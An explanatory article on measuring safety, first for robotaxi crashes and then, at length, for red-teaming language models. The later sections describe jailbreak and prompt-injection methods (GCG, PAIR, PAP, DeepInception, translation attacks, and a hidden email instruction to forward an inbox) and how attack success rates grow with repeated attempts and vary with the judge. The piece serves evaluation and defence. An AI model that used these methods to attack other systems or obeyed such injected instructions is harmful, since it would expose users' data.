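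Road mix is harder to correct for. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' complaint that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. Both Waymo and IIHS leave freeways out of the human figures, and Waymo adjusts for location within each city, but neither adjusts for time of day. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Without mileage figures by speed limit, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the roads. The result may not hold in a new city or on freeways.

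Per-mile rates also count miles driven empty the same as miles driven with people in the car. About half of Waymo's reportable crashes involved a vehicle with nobody inside to injure. Waymo responds that its injury count includes pedestrians and people in other cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. Since the airbag rate shows the same 82% reduction, empty seats probably don't explain most of the benefit.

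Some critics want to count only crashes that the self-driving car caused. Waymo counts every crash and regards fault as a question for the courts. In a mailing-list post called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Philip Koopman objects to companies counting only crashes where they were mostly to blame, or only insurance claims they paid.

His concern is justified for rear-end collisions. If a robotaxi brakes without good reason and the car behind hits it, the other driver may well be legally at fault. Waymo's rate of rear-end injury crashes is only 48% lower than that of human drivers, compared with 96% lower for intersection crashes. Rear-end crashes make up about half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and a count based on fault would leave out most of them because Waymo's car is usually the one hit. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor to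 just 10 of its 64 reportable crashes.

Insurance claims are still a useful cross-check because they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88% rarer than for human drivers, and bodily-injury claims were 92% rarer. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when the comparison was with people driving the newest cars, so the age of human-driven cars doesn't explain the difference.

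Koopman also warns that a good average can hide concentrated risk, for instance if a company makes its passengers safer at the expense of other people. Waymo's injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are 93% and 86% below its benchmarks, which is evidence that it isn't protecting passengers at their expense. In the smaller IIHS sample, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but that figure is based on three crashes.

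### The Cruise collision

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On October 24, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days Cruise halted its driverless service across the country.

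The department objected to how Cruise disclosed the crash as well as to the car. It said Cruise had shown officials video only up to the first stop and had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise insisted it had shown the full video. In 2024 the company admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that it had submitted a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

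Average rates would not have led to this decision. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable crashes by driverless Cruise cars, presumably including this one. Without it, Cruise's crash rate would have been 2.4% lower, whatever its mileage. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's. But Cruise's deployed cars were not dramatically different from human drivers in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users.

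A crash count also leaves out the worst part of the event, because it counts the impact and the dragging as one crash. The car might not have been able to avoid the impact, but the dragging should never have happened. The rest of the fleet ran the same software, so the next car in that situation could have pulled over too. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. The regulator therefore had good reason to act on a single case. It also had to consider that a crash rate based on a company's own reports depends on the accuracy of those reports.

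### Near misses

Crashes like this are too rare to predict from crash counts, so engineers look for warning signs that occur more often. A common one is time to collision, the time until two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds. If the tester sets a minimum of 1.5 seconds, the smallest value of (time to collision − 1.5) over the trip is a constraint margin in seconds. Fan and colleagues used signal temporal logic to compute similar margins for robot arms.

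But a car 2 metres away and closing at 1 metre per second is also 2 seconds from a collision. The faster car would hit with a hundred times the energy. Time to collision measures how near a crash was, but gives almost no information about how severe it would have been.

The crash reports offer indirect evidence that frequent minor events are poor predictors of serious ones. The IIHS sample, which includes all companies, contains 94 crashes in which a vehicle was backing up and 36 T-bone crashes, where the front of one car hits the side of another. Only 7 of the backing crashes were police-reportable, compared with 26 of the T-bones. Eliminating every backing crash would reduce the total count by 13% but the police-reportable count by only 4%. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither party's speed changed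 by as much as 1 mile per hour.

Even two measures of fairly serious crashes can rank a fleet's cities differently. Of Waymo's five cities, Los Angeles has the highest rate of injury crashes, at 0.86 per million miles, but ranks third for crashes with an airbag deployment, at 0.28, slightly below San Francisco and Phoenix. The airbag rates in these three cities are too close to rank with confidence.

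A near-miss count is therefore more likely to predict injuries if it separates different kinds of conflict and includes the speed at which the vehicles would have collided. Simulation can supply that speed. Waymo has also used simulation to study deaths. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each crash with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Such tests show that the software avoids mistakes people have already made, but they would not have revealed that a car might pull over with someone trapped underneath.

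### Limits set in advance

Robotaxi companies and their critics are still arguing about units that older industries fixed long ago. Aviation regulators in the US and Europe sort failures of an airliner's systems by their worst effect and give each class its own limit per flight hour:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | much harder work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
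| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | loss of the aircraft, many deaths | 1 in 1 billion |

Each limit applies to one type of failure, not to the whole aircraft. Regulators assumed that an airliner might have about a hundred types of catastrophic failure, so the total would be about one catastrophic failure per 10 million flight hours. For comparison, RAND's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles equals about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours of driving at 25 miles per hour.

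Nobody can verify a limit of one failure per billion flight hours by flying, because the 3/n rule would require 3 billion hours without a failure. Aircraft manufacturers instead calculate the rate from how often individual parts fail and how many would have to fail together. This works better for valves and wiring than for driving software, whose mistakes don't come from worn parts.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses different units depending on how often a system has to act. If a system acts no more than once a year, like the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, the standard limits the probability that it fails when needed. The strictest of the standard's four levels allows a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. If a system acts more often or continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and the strictest level allows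 between one per billion hours and one per 100 million hours.

A shutdown valve that fails once in 1,000 demands illustrates the reason for the switch. It will fail about once in 10,000 years if the plant needs it once in ten years, but about once every ten days if the plant needs it a hundred times a day. A failure rate per demand is therefore safe to rely on only when the number of demands is small and known. Risk per trigger for robot arms has the same weakness. Driving includes both continuous functions, such as keeping in lane, and rarely needed ones, such as braking for a child who runs into the road.

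Separate limits for each class also prevent a fleet from making up for extra serious crashes by having fewer lesser ones, which a weighted total would allow. Waymo's benchmarks imply that human drivers have about 377 injury crashes per 100 million miles, 21 of them serious. If each serious crash has a weight of 100 and each of the other 356 a weight of 1, the human total is 2,456. Over the same distance, a fleet with 24 serious crashes and 10 lesser ones would score 2,410 and pass, although it would seriously injure or kill people in more crashes than human drivers do. The same fleet would fail a separate limit of 21 serious crashes.

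Separate limits can lead to the opposite mistake, rejecting a fleet that almost anyone would rather share the road with. A fleet with 1 serious crash and 360 lesser ones would break a limit of 356 on lesser crashes, even though its weighted total is only 460. A regulator could avoid both mistakes by setting separate caps on serious crashes and deaths and using a weighted total for everything else. Waymo has driven enough miles for a regulator to check it against the cap on serious crashes, but not yet against the cap on deaths.

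## Attack success rates and the number of attempts

A robotaxi's exposure to risk depends on how far it drives, but attackers choose how many times to attack a language model. Developers use red-teaming to find weaknesses before attackers do. In red-teaming, people or programs act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and wants an answer that the model ought to refuse, such as help with a phishing website. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, who hides an instruction in something an agent will read while it works and succeeds if the agent obeys. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an email with hidden text telling the agent to forward the last month of internal messages. A user could trigger the attack by asking for a summary of the inbox.

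The attack success rate (ASR) that red teams report is normally the share of goals that attackers reach within the allowed number of attempts. For a prompt injection, a goal is one scenario, such as an agent reading an inbox that contains a malicious email. With 50 attempts per goal, the ASR can be 80% even if only 2% of attempts succeed.

### 392 tries against one

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that went wrong because the two methods collected different numbers of responses. The paper introduced a jailbreak method called Generation Exploitation and tested it on Llama 2 13B, a Meta model from 2023. The new method had an attack success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for an established method called GCG, and the paper concluded that the new method was more effective. But Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising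 one to the judge, while GCG refined each attack over 500 rounds and then collected a single response.

Comparing success rates for attacks that had different numbers of tries is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but the gap between them doesn't show which drug is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using versions of the attack from its 500 rounds.

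Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repetition can achieve by itself. Another research group had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, using 160 requests. Each method had about 50 tries per request, while the baseline, the plain request with no trick, had one. On Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that study, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0.31 for the baseline, 0.88 for the best method, and below 0.6 for most of the others. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model each unmodified request 50 times, with its output set to be unusually random, the ASR was 0.83.

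They used a different judge from the original study, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not directly comparable, although they expect the two judges to agree in most cases. Many of the requests were also fairly innocent (one asked how adult content creators manage their online presence), which raises all of these figures. Llama 2 is also far too old for these results to be evidence about today's models. Even so, a jailbreak method that gets 50 tries should have to beat the plain request repeated 50 times.

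An attack success rate (ASR) can be ambiguous even when a paper states the number of attempts. Some papers use "Top-1" ASR for the share of goals that at least one of several attacks reached, and others use it for the ASR of the single best attack. If ten attacks each work on a different tenth of the goals, the first figure is 100% and the second is 10%. The ASR also depends on whether the testers developed their attacks on the same requests they used for scoring, since attacks usually do worse on new ones.

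Comparisons between types of harm have a similar problem. A model may have a higher attack success rate for hate speech than for fraud only because whoever wrote the fraud requests made them easier to recognise as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if the requests in each category match what real users send.

### Unequal risk across requests

The effect of extra tries depends on how the risk is spread across requests. Suppose an attacker tries each of 100 requests 100 times, and the average success rate on a single try is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the attacker can expect about 63 requests to succeed at least once. If instead one request succeeds every time and the other 99 never do, the count is 1 after the first try and extra tries don't raise it.

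The ranking of two models by attack success rate can therefore reverse as the attacker gets more tries. Suppose attacks on Model X work half the time for 10 of the 100 requests and never for the rest, while attacks on Model Y work 1% of the time for every request.

| Tries per request | ASR, Model X | ASR, Model Y | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | Y |
| 10 | 10.0% | 9.6% | Y |
| 11 | 10.0% | 10.5% | X |
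| 100 | 10% | 63% | X |

A single attempt is five times as likely to succeed against X as against Y. But an attacker soon uses up X's ten weak points, while each further attempt on Y may find a new one.

The same thing happened when Chouldechova and colleagues varied the randomness of Llama 2's output. The ASR for one try stayed near 0.2, except at the highest settings, while the ASR for 49 tries climbed. With more randomness, the chance of success fell for many requests, but others went from practically no chance to a small one. The two changes roughly cancelled out in the single-try average. Over 49 tries, the small chances added up. (So do a judge's false alarms, which can make a harmless model look breakable.)

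Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this spread to predict how ASR will grow. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success, and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. After many tries, the share of requests that the attacker has not yet broken shrinks as a power of the number of tries. If a tester has already made n tries per request, the prediction for a larger number N is:

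ASR after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n tries) × (n ÷ N)^α

The tester estimates α from how often each request succeeded in the first n tries. α is small when many requests have a chance of success very close to zero on each try. If two models both have an ASR of 60% after 100 tries, but α is 0.4 for one and 0.1 for the other, the formula predicts ASRs of 84% and 68% after 1,000 tries.

Feng and colleagues predicted the ASR for 1,000 tries from 100 tries with an average error of less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They caution that α describes one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and may change if any of these does. The beta distribution also gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted ASR always rises towards 100% with more tries, which is too high if some requests would never work.

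They also recorded a real reversal, though between two attack methods rather than two models. Against GPT-4.1-mini, the method with the lower ASR on one try had the higher ASR by 15 tries.

### Prompt-injection results by number of tries

You need results for more than one number of attempts to check whether the ranking of models also changes, and few developers publish them. When VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how prompt-injection success grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

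Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes results from a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with government institutes and model developers. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from its public contests because they worked on many models. The table shows the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

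| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The three models rank in the same order at every attempt budget. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 tries, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that this later model did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt-injection test.

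Attack success rates differ widely between uses. Fable 5.1's average attack success rate of 1.0% combines 4.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen, 0.3% for coding agents and 0.0% for agents that call other software tools. A company that wants an agent to click through websites should plan on the 4.1% rather than the average.

The card also includes results for 200 attempts. In these tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then ran it on the same 40. Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker, with longer training and a wider range of attacks. All the models in this table reason step by step before they act, and none has Anthropic's extra injection filters.

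| Model | First attacker: attempts | First attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |

With either attacker, ranking the models by share of successful attempts gives the same order as ranking them by scenarios broken at least once, apart from ties, but the gaps between models differ greatly in size. The first attacker succeeded more than three times as often per attempt against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, yet broke only four more scenarios. The stronger attacker broke nearly every scenario in 200 attempts, so the scenario count hardly distinguishes Sonnet 5 from Opus 5, although attempts on Opus 5 were almost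 five times as likely to succeed.

Changing the attacker affects the ranking more than changing the number of attempts. Opus 5 is second best against the first attacker and worst against the stronger one. With two hundred tries, the first attacker broke 27 of Opus 5's 40 scenarios, while about nine in ten single attempts by the stronger attacker succeeded.

These figures don't always describe the model named in the row, because a safety filter passes some requests on to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the first attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the valid requests to Fable 5.1, including every successful attack. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of those attacks worked. The combined figure is the right one for a customer, whose agent would fall back on the older model too, but it is nearly useless for judging how well Anthropic trained Fable 5.1.

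In the smaller tests, some models rank differently depending on whether you count successful attempts or the scenarios in which they occurred. In 14 scenarios where agents operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5, out of 2,800 attempts each. The two successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, while all five against Opus 5 were in one, so Opus 5 did better by scenario count. Anthropic regards the difference in attempts as noise. The ranking also reversed for a pair with a larger gap in attempts. Attackers succeeded 100 times in four scenarios against Opus 5 without step-by-step reasoning, and 70 times in six scenarios against Fable 5. With only 14 scenarios, a difference of two could easily be chance.

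The results also fit with risk being concentrated in some scenarios. The next table compares the reported ASR with the rate the formula for independent attempts would give if every scenario were equally easy to break. The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the second from VentureBeat. Both rows describe older models, so they are useful only for the shape of the curve.

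| Model and test | Success on one try | Tries | ASR if risk were equal | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer by its screen | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding, first attacker | 2.7% | 200 | over 99% | 67.5% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, first attacker | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 17.5% |

In every row, the attacker gained much less from repetition than the formula predicts. Attacks succeed often in some scenarios but keep failing in others, so a developer can remove much of the risk by finding and fixing the weak scenarios. A scenario with no successes in 200 independent tries is still not proven safe, because by the 3/n rule from the mileage calculations, its true success rate could be up to 1.5% per try.

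Public contests provide a figure closer to what "attack success rate" sounds like. Gray Swan reported the results of a contest with more than 272,000 attempts, apparently the same one CAISI described, and divided the successful attacks on each model by all attempts on it. This rate can also mislead, because contestants choose where to spend their time. If they keep trying on a hard model but leave an easy one after the first success, the easy model will have few attempts and the hard one will have many failed attempts.

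### What an attack costs

Instead of fixing the number of tries, a tester can charge for them. Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, propose a cost-aware success rate for attacks that query a model repeatedly and adjust. They argue that each extra call gives the operator another chance to notice and step in. A failed attack scores 0, and a successful one scores:

score = 1 − c × (K ÷ N)²

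K is the number of calls after the first, N is the largest number allowed, and c sets the size of the penalty. Menon and Cheng use c = 0.2, so a success on the first call scores 1, one halfway through the allowed calls scores 0.95, and one at the end scores 0.8. The cost-aware rate is the average score over all requests.

The experiment used three small open models and 100 requests. The attack method PAIR had 20 rounds per request, while PAP had a single call, so PAP's score stays the same.

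| Model attacked | PAIR, ordinary ASR | PAIR, cost-aware | PAP, both measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 17.0% | 13.6% | 16.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.0% | 24.8% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr 7B | 60.0% | 48.0% | 60.8% |

On Vicuna and Mistral, PAIR has the higher ordinary ASR, but PAP scores higher when the metric penalizes calls. The lead on Mistral is 0.2 points, which is too small to be meaningful with about 100 requests.

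The reversals also depend on the formula comparing the number of rounds used, K, with each method's own maximum, N. PAIR's cost-aware ASR is exactly 80% of its ordinary ASR on every model, so every success received the full penalty, regardless of when it came. Menon and Cheng explain that PAIR used all 20 rounds in their experiments. GCG, which could use up to 250 rounds, lost only about 15% of its score. With a common maximum of 250, a success after 20 rounds would be penalized by about 0.1%, and PAIR would stay ahead of PAP on both Vicuna and Mistral. The metric can show what share of its allowed rounds a method used, but comparing how many rounds different methods need requires the same N for all of them.

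If detection is the reason for the penalty, it may be clearer to model detection directly. Suppose each try succeeds with chance p, and after each failed try the operator bans the attacker with chance d. Then:

chance of success before a ban = p ÷ (p + d × (1 − p))

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (p) and there is no monitoring, an attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds. If the operator catches 1% of failed attempts (d), the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to about 50%, and if it catches 10%, to about 9%. The formula assumes that a banned attacker can't open another account. It also requires an estimate of d, and Menon and Cheng leave the question of how well real detection works to later research.

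The number of calls is a poor measure of human effort, because a program can make a thousand calls unattended, while a skilled person may spend a day preparing five. Menon and Cheng mention other researchers who count the computation, text or time an attack takes. For attacks that need skill, a red team can report expert time to first success, the hours a specialist works before the first violation.

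Testers have to decide how to count experts who never succeed. Suppose five experts each spend up to 40 hours attacking a model. Three succeed, after 2, 5 and 9 hours, and the other two fail after using all 40. The average over the successes is about 5 hours, which makes the model look weaker than it is because it ignores 80 hours of failure. The median over all five is 9 hours, and it would be the same whether the other two needed 41 hours or 4,000. A useful report would give that median, the number of experts who failed, and how much the experts knew about the system beforehand.

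### Determined attackers and the choice of budget

The main objection to discounting attacks that take many attempts is that stolen messages harm the victim just as much after 200 tries as after one. A spy agency or a well-funded criminal may be willing to make that many attempts, and these attackers could do the most harm. With c at 0.2, the discounted ASR understates the risk only slightly, but a larger penalty could make a model that always breaks eventually look fairly safe, so it helps that Menon and Cheng want the ordinary ASR reported alongside the discounted one.

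An attack also has to be discovered only once. The first person may need a week to find it, but anyone can paste it afterwards. Anthropic's test of agents in web browsers used attacks that its testers had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Without extra safeguards, some still worked on every newer model tested. Expert time to first success is therefore a good estimate of how long a new defence will last against people starting from nothing, but not of how much effort an attack will take for those who come after them.

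Detection doesn't help when the attacker runs the model privately. Anyone can download Vicuna, Mistral and Zephyr and query them a million times with nobody watching. For such models, the ASR after a very large number of attempts is more relevant than any discounted figure.

Tests that allow many attempts can exaggerate the danger from some attackers. Anthropic calls its 200-attempt tests deliberately permissive because the attacker practises on the same scenarios used for scoring. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts raise the risk of being caught. A criminal trying to get into one company's email assistant may have only a few chances, so a skilled attacker's success rate within about ten attempts is a sensible measure of that threat. Tests with many attempts are less likely to exaggerate the danger of a jailbreak through an ordinary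 account, where the attacker can see every answer and immediately try again.

Mass attacks need a different calculation, which starts from the single-try success rate and the number of users who could receive the attack. If an attacker sends the same email to a thousand inboxes and the success rate is 0.1%, the attacker will hijack one agent on average. The outcomes are not independent, however, since the agents may all run the same model and read the same words. The email might fail everywhere or work in hundreds of inboxes.

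When one successful attack would be disastrous, no feasible number of failed attempts is enough to show that a system is safe to use. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discussed an agent that had withstood 6,000 attempts, but he still advised against using such a system where an injection could do irreversible damage. The 3/n rule would put the success rate below 0.05% per attempt, but only for attackers like those who had already tried, not for someone with a better method. An operator can limit that risk by restricting what the agent may do without a person's approval, so that a successful attacker gains less.

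## What counts as a harmful answer, and how harmful it is

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the judge as well as the attacker, and judges often disagree. In one test, Meta's Llama 3 responded to a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Two automatic judges flagged the story for violence, while two others treated it as parody and did not flag it.

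The example comes from *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which also reviews 76 papers on red-teaming. Only five of those papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or counted whatever their judge model classified as harmful.

### Eight judges, one set of answers

Wan and colleagues then held the answers fixed and changed only the judge. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, using GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to the request. One author labelled all 1,040 answers by hand and counted 48 successes. Eight automatic judges, four of them GPT-4o with different instructions, scored the same answers. In the table, a miss is an answer that the human labelled a success but the judge didn't, and a false alarm is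 the reverse.

| Judge | ASR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 3 | Misses | False alarms | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – | – |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 | 0.69 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 | 0.79 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 | 0.65 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 | 0.65 |
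| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 | 0.81 |

A judge can get the overall rate right and still be wrong about many of the answers. The judge with the 1–5 scale flagged 48 answers, as many as the human did, but the human had not flagged 16 of them.

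The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. Plain agreement means little here because successes are so rare. A judge that called every answer safe would agree with the human on 992 of the 1,040 answers, or 95%. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is how often two judges would agree if each flagged its usual share of answers at random. A judge that calls everything safe would score 0, and perfect agreement scores 1. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the human on 92.3% of answers, but chance alone would give 90.3%, so its kappa is only 0.21.

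All eight judges rejected 918 of the answers and accepted 10. They split on the other 112, which include 39 of the 48 answers the human labeled as successes. The judges therefore agree about the obvious failures, which are most of the data, but disagree about most of the answers that determine the ASR.

Some of these disagreements come from different rules. For a serious request, such as one about weapons, the human counted as harmful any answer that offered steps towards the goal, even if the steps might not work. Fake news counted only if it could cause harm, so obvious jokes didn't count. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation, and 23 of its 35 misses were answers to misinformation requests.

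The ASR also depends on the cutoff for success. The 1–5 judge's scores give an ASR of 4.6% if a score of 3 or more counts as a success, but 1.3% if only a 5 counts, as in some published work. Moving the cutoff on the 0–10 scale hardly changed the rate (5.6% to 6.2%), because the judge using that scale scored most answers near one end or the other.

Six of the eight judges put the two models within one percentage point of each other, as do the human labels. But the HarmBench classifier rates Llama 2 as more vulnerable, and OpenAI Moderation rates Llama 3 as more vulnerable. Only the second difference remains statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Changing the judge can therefore reverse a close comparison, but it didn't reverse a large one here. Under all eight judges, a much stronger attack, which edits the model itself to stop it refusing, beat GCG by at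 least 58 points.

The human labels are one person's judgments under one written rule, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point rather than the truth.

### Three procedures and eight attacks

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found much larger differences. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests for each combination of attack and model. They scored the results in three ways: by searching for refusal phrases, by using a classifier trained on human preferences, and by having the model Qwen3-30B rate how specific and convincing each answer was.

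| ASR | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks on all models | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Translation into rarer languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Vicuna, all attacks | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3 8B, all attacks | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B, all attacks | 45% | 15% | 10% |

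Translation ranks first of the eight attacks under two procedures and last under the third. When Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final answers from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Such an answer gives the attacker nothing, but checking for refusal phrases counts it as a success because it contains none. The classifier scores translation far higher than Qwen3-30B does and DeepInception far lower, so the procedures differ in more than strictness.

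The three models, by contrast, keep the same order under every procedure when all attacks are combined, so Nguyen and colleagues claim reversed rankings only for attack methods. The choice of judge therefore matters more to a red team choosing its most effective attack than to a buyer choosing among these three models, whose rates are far apart. The order of models can still change on a single attack. With DeepInception, Vicuna has a higher ASR than Qwen3 8B when answers are judged by refusal phrases (78% against 72%), but a lower one when Qwen3-30B is the judge (32% against 50%).

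These differences come partly from which answers each procedure evaluates. Some attacks produce several answers per request, and the classifier evaluates only the one that a separate model selects, while the other two procedures consider all of them. Nobody has checked Qwen3-30B against human labels in this setting, and some of the attacks also used it to write or select their prompts.

### How judge errors change the rate

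Two error rates determine how far a judge's ASR will be from the truth. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real violations that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it flags by mistake. If α is the true violation rate, the judge flags TPR × α of all answers correctly and FPR × (1 − α) wrongly:

expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

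Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show that two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores from the same judge. Both systems have a true rate of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, but it makes different kinds of mistake on each. The error rates in the table follow from the scores the researchers report.

| System | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected reported rate |
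|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 50% | 76% | 16% | 80% | 46% |
| N | 50% | 90% | 30% | 80% | 60% |

N looks 14 points more vulnerable than M only because the judge flags N's answers more readily. Testing the judge's overall accuracy on each system would not reveal the problem.

The same thing happened in the data from Wan and colleagues. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of the 22 human-labelled successes on Llama 2 but only 10 of the 26 on Llama 3, which made Llama 3 look safer. OpenAI Moderation wrongly flagged 11 Llama 2 answers and 34 Llama 3 answers, which made Llama 3 look more vulnerable. Of those 34 answers, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and weapons. OpenAI Moderation checks the answer without the request, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

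Using the same judge for every model is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers measure the judge's errors separately for each system and each attack method.

### When violations are rare

False alarms matter most when a model is fairly safe, because the judge has so many safe answers to misclassify. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, of which 0.1% are real violations. The judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, which makes it better than most of the judges tested above.

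| | Number of answers | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 100 | 90 |
| Safe answers | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,089 |

The reported rate is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only one in twelve flagged answers is a real violation. If the developer halves the number of real violations, the reported rate falls only to 1.04%.

In principle, the tester can solve the formula for the true rate:

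α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

With exact error rates, this recovers the true rate of 0.1%. But if the tester believes the FPR is 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate is 0.21%, more than double. Measuring an FPR of about 1% to within 0.1 percentage points would take roughly 38,000 hand-labelled safe answers. It would be much less work for people to read the 1,089 flagged answers and keep the 90 real violations, though they would also have to read a sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many violations the judge missed.

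Repeated attempts make it more likely that a judge will wrongly count a goal as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a 1% false positive rate, if its errors are independent, would report success on 39.5% of goals after 50 attempts at each, even if no attempt had worked. In their own tests, they sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times. The attack success rate was 100% when judged by refusal phrases, 50% when judged by Qwen3-30B, and about 42% in an informal reading by one of the researchers.

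### Grading how useful an answer is

Yes-or-no judging also treats a vague answer and a complete one as equal. An influential early attempt to grade them came from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Their judge model decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 for yes, 0 for no), then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

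score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

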